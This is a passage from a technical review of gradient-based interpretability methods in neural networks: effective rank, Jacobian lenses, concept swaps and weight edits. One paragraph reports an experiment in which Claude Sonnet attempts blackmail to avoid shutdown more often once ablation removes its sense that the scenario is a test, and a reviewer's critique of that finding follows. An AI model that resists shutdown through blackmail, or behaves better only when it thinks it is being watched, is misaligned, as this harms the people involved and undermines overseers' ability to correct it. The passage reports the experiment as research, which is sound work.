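One of their test functions is z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, where z is a single projection of x. The linear term is enough to find the direction, so p = 1. For d = 100 and δ = 0.5, the formula gives 1,000 examples, while predicting the fourth-degree term accurately would take on the order of 100 million. In experiments with d = 100, the angle between the leading eigenvector and the true direction became small while the prediction error was still large. Zhu and colleagues also proved that one step of a recursive feature machine then stretches the inputs along the relevant directions and scales the others almost equally, which helps explain why predictions improve in later steps.

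Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, prove a result that seems to contradict this. They propose a simplified model of how networks learn features layer by layer, and compare it with recursive feature machines on a purely quadratic target. In that comparison, the relevant subspace's share of the trace of G tends to zero as d grows, even if the gradients are averaged over unlimited fresh data. The assumptions of the two theorems differ in several ways.

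| | Zhu and colleagues | Dandi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each coordinate is +1 or −1 | Independent normal coordinates |
| Target | Polynomial whose part of degree up to p varies along all relevant directions | Purely quadratic |
| Number of examples | About d^(p+δ) | At most about d^(2−δ) |
| Quantity measured | Angle between the first r eigenvectors and the relevant subspace | Share of the trace of G in the relevant subspace |
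| Result as d grows | The angle tends to zero | The share tends to zero |

The two results are compatible because they apply to different numbers of examples. A purely quadratic target has no linear part from which its directions could be learned, so p is 2 and the recovery theorem needs more than d² examples. The negative result applies only below d². For d = 1,000, the threshold is about a million examples.

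The measures differ too, and the leading eigenvectors can be right even when the relevant subspace holds a small share of the trace. With d = 1,000, the fitted quadratic function has about half a million coefficients. If we estimate them from 10,000 examples, the errors add up to roughly fifty times the signal, so the relevant subspace holds only about 2 percent of the trace. But the signal is concentrated in a few directions, while the errors are spread over a thousand.

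Dandi and colleagues use this concentration by averaging y xxᵀ over the examples, where y is the target value, and keeping only the r eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. This recovers the subspace once the number of examples is large compared with d log d, which is far below d². The fitted function's coefficients are approximately a multiple of the same average, so the leading eigenvectors of G may also approximate the subspace. The proof doesn't bound the approximation error tightly enough to show whether they do.

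In both theorems, G describes the fitted function correctly. With too few examples, that function responds to hundreds of irrelevant directions. G likewise shows what a trained network's output responds to, whether or not the response reflects anything true about the task.

### One G, many hidden layers

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute f(x) = x₁ as σ(x₁) − σ(−x₁), where σ is the ReLU function. A network with four units can use the directions u = (0.6, 0.8) and u′ = (0.6, −0.8) instead:

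f(x) = [σ(u·x) − σ(−u·x) + σ(u′·x) − σ(−u′·x)] / 1.2.

The outputs of each pair of units sum to a linear function, and x₂ cancels between the pairs. Both networks have the same G at the input, with a 1 in the first diagonal position and zeros elsewhere. But WᵀW has diagonal entries 2 and 0 in the first network, and 1.44 and 2.56 in the second. The second network's weights amplify x₂ most, although x₂ has no effect on its output.

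*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) works out all the exact solutions of this kind for linear targets. With two hidden units, both must lie along the target's direction, pointing opposite ways. With four or more, there are infinitely many solutions in which the units point at any chosen angle below 90 degrees to that direction. All of them have zero loss and the same G, and training started at any of them would stay there.

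Training from small random weights nevertheless leads to the aligned solutions. Tsikouras and colleagues proved this for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is negligible, so training turns every unit towards the target's direction. The units then grow without losing their alignment. The solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights are also aligned. The agreement between the weights and G therefore results from how the network was trained, and we can't infer it from G alone.

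Even among aligned networks, G at the input doesn't show how much each unit contributes, which depends on the initial weights. In 20 training runs at each of three widths, the contributions predicted from the initial weights had a correlation of at least 0.948 with the actual ones, on a logarithmic scale. Ablating a unit removes its contribution, so the same ablation can do a lot of damage in one network and very little in another that computes the same function. We would have to compute G and S at the hidden layer to tell these networks apart.

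## How many directions affect the output of a language model?

The eigenvalues of G at a hidden layer show how many directions the output responds to. Three papers give very different counts, using different matrices and formulas. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) estimates about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) finds about 7 of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives 57 for a version of the same Llama model and 139 of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B.

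### Several kinds of effective rank

The rank of a matrix like G is its number of nonzero eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue of one millionth counts as much as an eigenvalue of 100. An effective rank gives small eigenvalues less weight. The sampling theorem of Holodnak and colleagues used the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. Sarkar and Deka's definition divides each eigenvalue by the sum to get a share pᵢ, and then takes the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

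effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

This measure equals k when there are k equal eigenvalues. The participation ratio, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, also equals k in that case but falls faster when a few eigenvalues dominate.

Fernando and Guitchounts apply the entropy formula to the squared singular values of a Jacobian, which are the eigenvalues of JᵀJ. The original formula, as *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) restates it, uses singular values without squaring them. The choice matters a lot. Suppose J has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, so JᵀJ has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1.

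| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sum of eigenvalues divided by the largest | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 |
| Entropy, squared singular values | 19.7 |
| Entropy, unsquared singular values | 88.2 |
| Number of eigenvalues above 0.01 | 100 |

The 99 weaker directions together account for half of the total mean squared slope here, even though two of the measures give an effective rank below 4.

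### An estimate from counts of features

Sarkar and Deka define the causal dimensionality of a layer as the entropy effective rank of the average of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the logits. This is the gradient covariance for many outputs, and its effective rank cannot exceed 2,304. They consider it too expensive to compute, at about 2,300 backward passes per input, and use sparse autoencoders instead. (Random probes would reduce the cost per input, but an effective rank near 2,000 would still take thousands of them.)

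Each direction in an autoencoder's dictionary is called a feature. They scored each feature by multiplying its activation by the slope along it and averaging the size of the product over 200 texts. They then counted the features that scored above a threshold, which they chose so that 2 percent of the features passed in a dictionary of 16,384. They kept the same threshold for six larger dictionaries, each twice the size of the one before. The counts were 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427. They fitted the last four counts with the curve κ(1 − e^(−m/τ)), where m is the size of the dictionary and κ is the level at which the curve would flatten out. The figure of 1,990 is the fitted value of κ.

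The last doubling of the dictionary raised the count by 87 percent, so the counts show no sign of flattening. Refitting the curve to resampled points gave a 95 percent interval of 545 to 5,130 for the estimate of 1,990. Sarkar and Deka accept that this estimate is only good to an order of magnitude, but regard its ratio to the 2,304 dimensions as robust because two kinds of curve gave 0.86 and 0.77. But the ratio is the estimate divided by a constant, so it is just as uncertain, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.23.

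Even a clear plateau would give the number of features, which could exceed the number of directions because several features can lie along almost the same direction. In another series of autoencoders, which differed in how many features were active at once, 28,801 features passed the threshold. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to the differing activity and point out that features are not independent dimensions. The same objection applies to the series they used for the estimate. Their proof that the count converges to a number of eigenvalues assumes that the dictionary eventually covers every direction that matters, but it doesn't rule out several features covering the same direction.

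The count also depends on the autoencoder. Replacing the trained encoder, which computes the features' activations, with a random one raised the count from 328 to 3,040, even though the language model, and therefore G, stayed the same. The participation ratio of about 280 also depends on the autoencoder, because it was computed from the feature scores and not from eigenvalues.

Some of the agreement between models follows from how the threshold was set. Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B both have 328 features above the threshold because Sarkar and Deka set each model's threshold at the top 2 percent of 16,384 features. The count is constant across eight layers for the same reason. The threshold's value is measured, and it fell by a factor of 20 from layer 1 to layer 23. Applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller model gave 336 features, which suggests that the scores have similar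 distributions in the two models but doesn't measure the rank of either.

In their main comparison, the number of features that were ever active grew 15.6-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, while the number that passed the threshold grew only 4.35-fold. This supports the claim that larger dictionaries mostly add features with little effect, but only if the threshold is strict enough. With a threshold one tenth as high, the number that passed grew 21-fold.

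Sarkar and Deka also tested the method on an artificial model with 64 dimensions and 500 features, where they knew which 50 features affected the output. They trained 24 autoencoders on it, and none recovered any of the 50 directions, even when a cosine similarity of 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) counted as a match. The test didn't check the number of directions, so it doesn't directly refute the estimate of 1,990. But it shows that features with high scores need not point along directions that affect the output, and Sarkar and Deka conclude that their count "does not recover a causal basis".

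### Multiplying the Jacobians of the layers

Fernando and Guitchounts compute the Jacobian of each layer and multiply the Jacobians from a starting layer to the last one. By the chain rule, this product describes how a small change at the start affects the final residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer's Jacobian alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 Jacobians. The full product has an effective rank of 5.9 in Gemma 4 E4B and about 42 in OLMo 3 7B, down from about 326 in OLMo before training.

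Multiplying the Jacobians of many layers can turn a small difference in sensitivity between directions into a very large one. Suppose a layer doubles changes along one direction and leaves changes along another the same. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ are then 4 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 1.65. After ten such layers the eigenvalues are about a million and 1, which gives an effective rank of almost exactly 1. This example assumes that every layer amplifies the same direction, but in Llama the leading output directions of one layer match the leading input directions of the next hardly better than chance. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the concentration depends on how the Jacobians' eigenvectors overlap. When they made each Jacobian's eigenvectors perpendicular and kept its eigenvalues the same, Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

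These products differ from the derivatives of a model reading text, because Fernando and Guitchounts passed the activation of one word through each layer without the preceding words. In normal use, attention combines information from several words, and a change at one word can influence the predictions at later ones. In the experiment with altered eigenvectors, they also averaged each layer's Jacobian over 1,000 texts before multiplying, and a product of averages can differ from an average of products. For example, if two layers both multiply by 1 on half of the inputs and both by −1 on the other half, each average is 0 and so is their product, although the two layers together multiply by 1 on every input.

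For Llama they kept at most 512 singular values, so the effective rank of 436 for the last layer may well be too low. This limit matters much less for a product with an effective rank of 7. More importantly, the products end at the final residual stream, unlike in Sarkar and Deka's definition. Llama rescales that vector to a standard size before computing the logits, so a change that only lengthens it barely affects the prediction. A direction can therefore dominate the product without much influence on the next word.

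### A rank measured on activations

A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to an activation to change a model's behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that experimenters cannot identify a unique steering vector from the model's behaviour, because any two vectors that differ by a direction that J maps to zero have the same effect on the output to first order. They cite the effective ranks of 57 and 139 as evidence that J maps many directions to zero.

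However, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed these ranks from the activation covariance S, by collecting activations on 200 prompts and counting the singular values of S above 0.01. At three depths, the counts ranged from 57 to 63 in Llama and from 116 to 139 in Qwen. An appendix presents 57 and 139 as ranks of the Jacobian, although they acknowledge that they did not directly verify the connection. In the three-unit network discussed earlier, the unit with no variance had the steepest slope, so the rank of S doesn't determine the rank of the Jacobian. With 200 prompts, S can have at most 199 nonzero eigenvalues after centring. The count also depends on the scale of the activations, because the threshold is fixed and multiplying every activation by ten multiplies the eigenvalues of S by 100.

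Their own measurements of the logits are evidence against the small ranks. They added a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector and equal to it in length. If only 59 directions mattered in the middle of Llama, where they intervened, a random vector would have about 12 percent of its length in the space they span. Yet across both models and five traits, the random vector changed the logits 54 to 105 percent as much as the steering vector did. In the main test, with ten random directions, scores for traits such as formality and politeness changed by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. The logits therefore respond to many directions that have little effect on these traits.

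### Few directions per input, many over a corpus

An average over inputs can have a much higher rank than the matrix for any single input. For example, suppose a residual stream has three dimensions, and the gradient of a single output is (1, 0, 0) on a third of the inputs, (0, 1, 0) on another third and (0, 0, 1) on the rest. Each outer product has rank one, so only one direction matters on any given input. Their average is one third of the identity matrix, which has an effective rank of 3. With 2,304 such groups of inputs in 2,304 dimensions, the average would have full rank even though only one direction would matter on each input.

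Similarly, if the only plausible next words are "is" and "are", one direction affects a language model's probabilities most, and that direction is different in a sentence with other candidates. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) relates the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix at the final layer to the probabilities of the possible next words, weighted by how far apart the model's output vectors for those words are.

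In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed the Fisher version, JᵀFJ, for single inputs at earlier layers. Its effective rank in GPT-2 Small was about 17 percent of the 768 dimensions at layer 11 and 2.4 percent at layer 3. In two models with 8 billion parameters, it was close to 0.1 percent of the 4,096 dimensions, but they approximated the matrix with 50 directions, so the effective rank could not have exceeded 50.

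The argument is weaker for the plain JᵀJ in Sarkar and Deka's definition. Gemma has 256,000 logits, and a direction counts if it changes any of them, even the logit of a very improbable word. A single input could therefore give a matrix of rank 2,304.

A small sample limits the rank of a gradient covariance estimate, so it can hide the difference in rank between one input and a corpus. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) estimates gradient covariance from 200 samples for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and warns that the effective ranks depend on the sample.

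Averaging J before squaring gives another matrix. In the running example, this matrix has rank one while G has rank two, because the slope along x₂ averages to zero. Averaging can also flatten a spectrum. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) constructs matrices with identical, rapidly decaying singular values but differently ordered directions, and proves that their average approaches a flat spectrum. The paper also reports computing 768 Jacobians in each of four language models and finding that the average Jacobian had different leading singular values and directions from the individual ones.

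### Which disagreements remain?

| | Sarkar and Deka | Fernando and Guitchounts | Venkatesh and Kurapath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended matrix | Average of JᵀJ | Product of layer Jacobians | J |
| Source of the number | Feature counts | Singular values of the product | Singular values of S |
| End point | Logits | Final residual stream | None |
| Starting point | Layer 12 of 26 | First layer | A quarter of the way through |
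| Formula | Entropy in the definition, fitted plateau in practice | Entropy of squared singular values | Count above 0.01 |
| Result | About 1,990 of 2,304 | 6.7 of 4,096 | 57 of 4,096 and 139 of 2,048 |

The ranks of 57 and 139 don't conflict with the other two results, because they describe how activations vary. The 7 and the 1,990 could both be right, since they come from different models, starting layers and end points, but the 1,990 is too uncertain to compare with the 7. None of the three papers computed the eigenvalues of the averaged JᵀJ for the logits, so they don't show whether its effective rank in a middle layer is in the tens, the hundreds or the thousands.

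In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged the Jacobian from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B to the final residual stream over 1,000 prompts, and found that the singular values of the average decay rapidly. This doesn't determine the effective rank of the averaged JᵀJ. That matrix equals E[J]ᵀE[J] plus a term for how J varies between inputs, which could be large in directions where the average Jacobian is small.

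Noroozi and colleagues also removed the 768 directions with the smallest singular values, a third of the total, from every activation. These directions have the least influence on average, but removing them still increased the loss. On a scale where 0 percent is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero and 100 percent is the loss of the intact model, the result was 95 percent at layer 12 and 92 percent at layer 20. Some of the increase may come from removing a constant part of the activation, because they set these components to zero rather than to their means. They warn that directions with little average influence may matter in particular contexts.

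## Does selecting directions by gradient work in practice?

When Noroozi and colleagues removed the one-third of directions with the least average influence, their language model's loss still rose. Other researchers select directions by gradient for more specific purposes, such as finding interpretable features, deleting memorised text or swapping one concept for another in a language model. Their interventions test whether the selected directions have the effects expected from the gradients.

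### Building coordinates backwards from the output

Bushnaq and colleagues developed the Local Interaction Basis, which uses activation covariance and gradients to find new coordinates for each layer of a network. They hoped that each coordinate would have a clear meaning and affect only a few coordinates in the next layer. The method whitens each layer's activations along their principal components (the eigenvectors of S), rotates them to align with the directions that most influence the next layer, and scales these directions by their influence. It also drops directions with almost no variance or influence.

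Bushnaq and colleagues find the influential directions by stacking the Jacobians of all data points into a matrix and taking its right singular vectors. The matrix has a row for each next-layer coordinate at each data point. Its right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of the gradient covariance in whitened coordinates, and the corresponding eigenvalues are the squared singular values divided by the number of data points.

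The procedure works backwards from the last layer, where it only subtracts the mean and rotates to the principal components. Each Jacobian therefore maps to a layer that is already in its new coordinates. The scaling has enlarged the influential coordinates, so changes in them get more weight.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the connections between layers by multiplying each coordinate's value by the derivative of each next-layer coordinate with respect to it. They took the root mean square over the data, because positive and negative effects would cancel in a plain sum. Then they removed as many of the weakest connections as they could without lowering performance by more than a set amount, and compared the result with principal components alone.

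In the five small transformers that add numbers modulo 113, the new method selected fewer directions that later layers ignore, but its directions weren't clearly easier to interpret. These networks represent numbers by waves of different frequencies, so a simple feature should follow a single wave. Among the top ten directions in each layer, a single wave explained more than 90 percent of the variance for 74 directions with the new method and for 68 with principal components. The whole difference came from one network, and in the other four, principal components were slightly ahead, 63 to 61. The new coordinates needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the following fully connected layer in only three.

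The results were clearer for five small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 pictures. In every network, the new coordinates needed fewer connections between every pair of layers. They also isolated the difference between animals and vehicles in a single direction per layer, while principal components spread it over several. The last layer's direction distinguished a random animal from a random vehicle 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 94.6 percent for the network's full output. When the researchers set the component along this direction to its average for the picture's true category, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. This confirms that the output depends on the direction as expected, but it isn't a way to build a better classifier because the intervention uses the correct answer.

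The method did not make language models easier to interpret. In a middle layer of GPT-2 small, a word's position in the text explained about 97 percent of the variance in the first four directions. Principal components gave very similar directions. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. One had its highest values mainly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain the texts where it had intermediate values. With either set of coordinates, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 percent of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new coordinates had only a slight and noisy advantage. In Tinystories-1M, a much smaller model trained on simple stories, the new coordinates consistently required fewer connections across attention and fully connected layers, but the directions were no more interpretable.

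Bushnaq and colleagues suspect they were wrong to assume that a language model has no more features than dimensions. If it has more, no choice of axes can give each feature its own axis, however accurately the gradients rank the directions.

### Removing weights that matter little on average

An experimenter can also remove directions from a network's weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) to stop language models from reciting their training data.

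Let a be the activation that enters a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the prediction's log-probability at the output Wa. Adding a small multiple of uvᵀ to W moves the output along u, by an amount proportional to v·a. The slope along this weight direction is therefore (u·g)(v·a). If the squares of the two factors are uncorrelated, the mean squared slope is

(uᵀGu)(vᵀAv),

where G is the gradient covariance at the layer's output and A is the average of aaᵀ, an activation covariance without centring. This approximation is known as K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It replaces one enormous matrix over all pairs of weights with two matrices of manageable size.

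Merullo and colleagues wrote W as a sum of terms c uvᵀ, one for each pair of an eigenvector u of G and an eigenvector v of A. They ranked the pairs by the product of their eigenvalues, λμ, kept the top pairs until their products reached 60 percent of the total, and set c to zero for the rest. By the earlier KL approximation, removing one term should change the predictions by about ½c²λμ. The ranking leaves out c², so it measures how sensitive the output is to each weight direction but not how much weight the edit removes there.

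They edited three of the later layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. The table compares this edit with two others. One removes the smallest singular values of W and uses no data. The other, BalancedSubnet, learns which weights to switch off from examples of memorised text. Perplexity measures prediction error on ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
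|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Ranking by λμ | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular values of W | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Ranking by λμ worked much better than BalancedSubnet on quotations that neither edit had used. But ranking by the singular values of W, which involves no gradients, did about as well. The gradients helped more in a smaller version of the model, where the λμ edit left 27.7 percent of the quotations intact and the singular-value edit left 39.6 percent. They also helped in an image classifier that had memorised random labels for a tenth of its training pictures. Both edits reduced recall of those labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, but accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent with the λμ edit and only to 67.8 percent with the singular-value edit.

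The edit to OLMo also damaged some abilities other than recitation. Performance stayed at 95 to 106 percent of its original level on logical reasoning, and at 93 to 99 percent on questions whose answers were in a supplied text. It fell to 74 to 86 percent on factual questions without such a text, and to 66 to 74 percent on mathematics. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among factual questions, accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78 percent on the heads of companies but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

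Merullo and colleagues explain that each memorised example has steep slopes in its own weight directions, and that these directions largely cancel in the average. Squared slopes can't cancel, but, as shown earlier, their average can be small even when the slopes are steep on a few inputs. The bottom of the ranking can therefore include directions that are essential for a few inputs, which would explain why the rare facts were lost. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether arithmetic gets worse because the model memorised sums or because it relies on precise but rarely used calculations.

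### Averaging the Jacobian itself

Signs can cancel if we average J instead of JᵀJ. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use this cancellation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each layer, they compute the Jacobian from the residual stream at one word to the final residual stream at that word and all later ones, and average it over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying this average by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits gives one vector for each word in the vocabulary. Apart from a final normalisation, each vector is the average gradient of that word's logit at the current and later positions.

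To read an activation, the Jacobian lens multiplies it by the averaged Jacobian, applies the model's usual output step and lists the words with the highest scores. The older logit lens applies the output step directly to the activation, as if the averaged Jacobian were the identity matrix.

In the running example, G includes x₂, but the average Jacobian leaves it out because its slope averages to zero. Gurnee and colleagues want this cancellation because they are looking for concepts that the model is generally disposed to mention, apart from their use in a particular context. But this also means the lens can miss directions that strongly affect the output in ways that depend on context.

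The vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors can span almost the entire residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore consider only sums of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive coefficients. These sums explained at most 10 percent more of the activations' variance than sums of random vectors did.

### Exchanging concepts inside a model

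Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts by expressing part of the activation as a combination of the two lens vectors and swapping the coefficients. They leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with coefficients of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" would then have 1 for "spider" and 5 for "ant".

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the lens vectors of that item and another moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials. The researchers also built a vector for each concept from the model's activations and split it into two parts, a sum of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping along it succeeded in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. The two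 changes had the same length, so part of this difference follows from how lens vectors are defined. They are average gradients of word logits, and a step along a gradient changes the output more than a step of equal length in another direction.

Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a better test. Sonnet normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the researchers swapped the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6, although neither vector is the one for "6". Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the matching answer in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than direct swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's layers. If the "ant" swap worked only because the "ant" vector contains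 part of the vector for "6", both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

The model can also use a single concept to answer several kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first after only 76 of 192 swaps, or 101 when the swaps were twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts, especially numbers, whose component along their lens vector was weak before the swap.

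Even a strong readout doesn't prove that the model uses the concept for a given task. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the question was. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

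In a broader ablation, the researchers removed the components along the ten most active lens vectors at each word, over a range of layers. They left in place the vectors for the ten words the model was most likely to output next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. Scores for judging sentiment, finding answers in a text and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed, while scores for translation and summarisation fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Scores on mathematical word problems fell less if the model could write out its steps.

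Gurnee and colleagues used ablation to check whether Sonnet behaves well because it recognises a test. In a fictional scenario, the model learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. When they removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

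### How well do the lens results carry over?

Anthropic requested a public review of this work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer finds the evidence that models store intermediate results in readable directions convincing, especially the evidence from questions with an unspoken step. But the reviewer expects more error in interventions than in readouts, because an averaged Jacobian gives only a rough direction for a concept. Ablating that direction removes only part of the concept, and pushing along it also pushes along its error. The reviewer also questions the blackmail result, because removing the vector for "fake" makes the model less likely to write the word, and whatever the model writes affects what it does next.

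The reviewer and two colleagues repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens computed from 25 short texts. Swaps weakly affected which item the model named. Tests in which the intermediate concept was in another language succeeded. The experiments on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the replication contained mistakes or Qwen is less capable. For factual questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have related vectors. The separation that Gurnee and colleagues found between intermediate concept and answer has therefore still not been clearly confirmed outside Claude.

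On GPT-2, the lens does worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next word from an earlier layer, at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also does worse at predicting the words up to five places ahead, a task closer to its purpose. Using 150 texts instead of 30 doesn't change this, and the review found that even 10 are usually enough. Leaving out the first words of each text improves the lens's ranking of the correct word up to twentyfold, but it still does worse than the logit lens. As Bushnaq and colleagues noted, GPT-2's activation vector at the first position is unusually long. This may distort the average.

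These results limit the claim that the averaged Jacobian generally corrects the logit lens. They are weaker evidence about intermediate concepts, because predicting the next word is a different task. In Claude, too, the lens rarely shows the next word before the last few layers. The GPT-2 comparison included no swaps or ablations, so it doesn't test whether lens vectors are good directions for intervention.

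### Waking a dormant pathway

Intervening on a direction can have the expected effect even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. In the three-unit network discussed earlier, this happens for a mixture of two directions, d and m. Activations vary along d, but this has no effect on the output. Moving along m would change the output, but activations never vary along it. Makelov and colleagues call d disconnected and m dormant. If two inputs differ by δ along d, patching along αd + βm moves the activation by αβδ along m. Since the squares of the weights α and β add up to 1, this movement is largest when the weights are equal.

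Makelov and colleagues found their example in GPT-2 small with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a chosen effect on the output. The search can return any direction with that effect, including a mixture of d and m. Such mixtures are easy to find among a layer's hidden units because the next matrix compresses 3,072 units to 768 numbers, leaving at least 2,304 dimensions disconnected. Even after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the original.

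The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patches along trained directions could make the model complete a sentence about one landmark's location with another landmark's location. Patching the layer's full activation, or patching along the direction without its disconnected part, had almost no such effect. Makelov and colleagues also showed that editing one layer's weights slightly to change a fact is nearly equivalent to intervening along a single direction. This may explain why such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

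A gradient can't contain a disconnected part, because the slope along d is zero. Makelov and colleagues used a gradient as an example of successful patching in the same name-completion task. They computed the gradient, with respect to the residual stream after layer 8, of the difference in three later heads' attention to the two names. This difference is a nearly linear function of the residual stream, so the gradient remains valid for large changes. Patching along it reduced the preference for the correct name by 111.5 percent, so the model on average preferred the wrong name. With the part that the three heads can't read removed, the reduction was still 106.5 percent. A direction trained at the same place had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient. Activations along both directions also differed clearly between the two possible orders of the names, so neither direction was dormant.

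But a gradient can still combine a dormant direction with one that the network uses. The three-unit network has hidden values (x, 0, x) and returns 2h₂ + h₃, so its gradient is (0, 2, 1). Patching along this gradient from an input x′ changes h₂ by 0.4(x′ − x) and h₃ by 0.2(x′ − x). The output changes by the full x′ − x, but four fifths of that change passes through h₂, which is always zero in normal use. The oblique projection from SG avoids this, as shown earlier.

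Lens vectors are averaged gradients, so swaps along them could have the same problem. They account for little of the variance but have a large effect on the output, as directions with steep slopes and little variation would. One test makes this explanation less likely for the questions with an unspoken step. Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate concept from average activations, without using gradients. Swapping along the part of this direction outside the lens vectors changed the answer in 28 percent of trials, but in only 6 percent when they held the concept's lens components at their original values in all layers. This suggests that later layers write the concept into the lens directions even when the swap doesn't change those directions itself, which they wouldn't do if the lens directions were dormant.

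### Grouping components into mechanisms

Researchers can also use gradients to decide which parts of a network belong together. Some methods split a network's weights into many simple components, each of the form uvᵀ, and then group the components into mechanisms. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner's work at Goodfire, tested ways of measuring similarity for the grouping step. Coactivation treats two components as similar if they matter on the same inputs. Fisher similarity compares the components' output gradients, which describe how they change the predictions. Mayner predicted in advance that Fisher similarity would recover the mechanisms better.

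The opposite happened in 20 small networks with known mechanisms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance, coactivation scored 0.992 and Fisher similarity scored −0.012, no better than a random shuffle. Full K-FAC, which combines gradients with activations, scored only 0.248 but was much better at judging pairs. It gave a pair from the same mechanism a higher similarity than a pair from different mechanisms 94 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for Fisher similarity. The algorithm therefore lost much of the information in K-FAC when it formed groups.

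Output gradients describe what a component changes but not when it is active. Fisher similarity can therefore merge two mechanisms that respond to different inputs but push the output in the same direction. Mayner confirmed this with artificial components that had independent triggers but the same effect on the output. Coactivation scored 0.484 higher than Fisher similarity on these components. The labels in the 20 networks may also favour coactivation, because they group components by the input feature each one serves, and components that serve the same feature tend to be active together.

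Fisher similarity did better on 27 artificial decompositions, scoring 0.361 while coactivation stayed at chance. This shows that gradients can help when activity doesn't distinguish related from unrelated pairs, but not that they improve on a measure that works.

Mayner then compared the measures on a language model with 67 million parameters, dividing its components into 1,024 groups. When the model ran on only a limited number of groups, those based on coactivation preserved its predictions better than those based on Fisher similarity or K-FAC. The coactivation groups also captured specific abilities better. In one sentence that needed a closing parenthesis, removing the groups selected by coactivation lowered the log-probability of the parenthesis by 18.3, while removing those selected by K-FAC lowered it by 5.7. However, removing the K-FAC groups disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated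 text less.

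## How closely do first-order predictions match measured effects?

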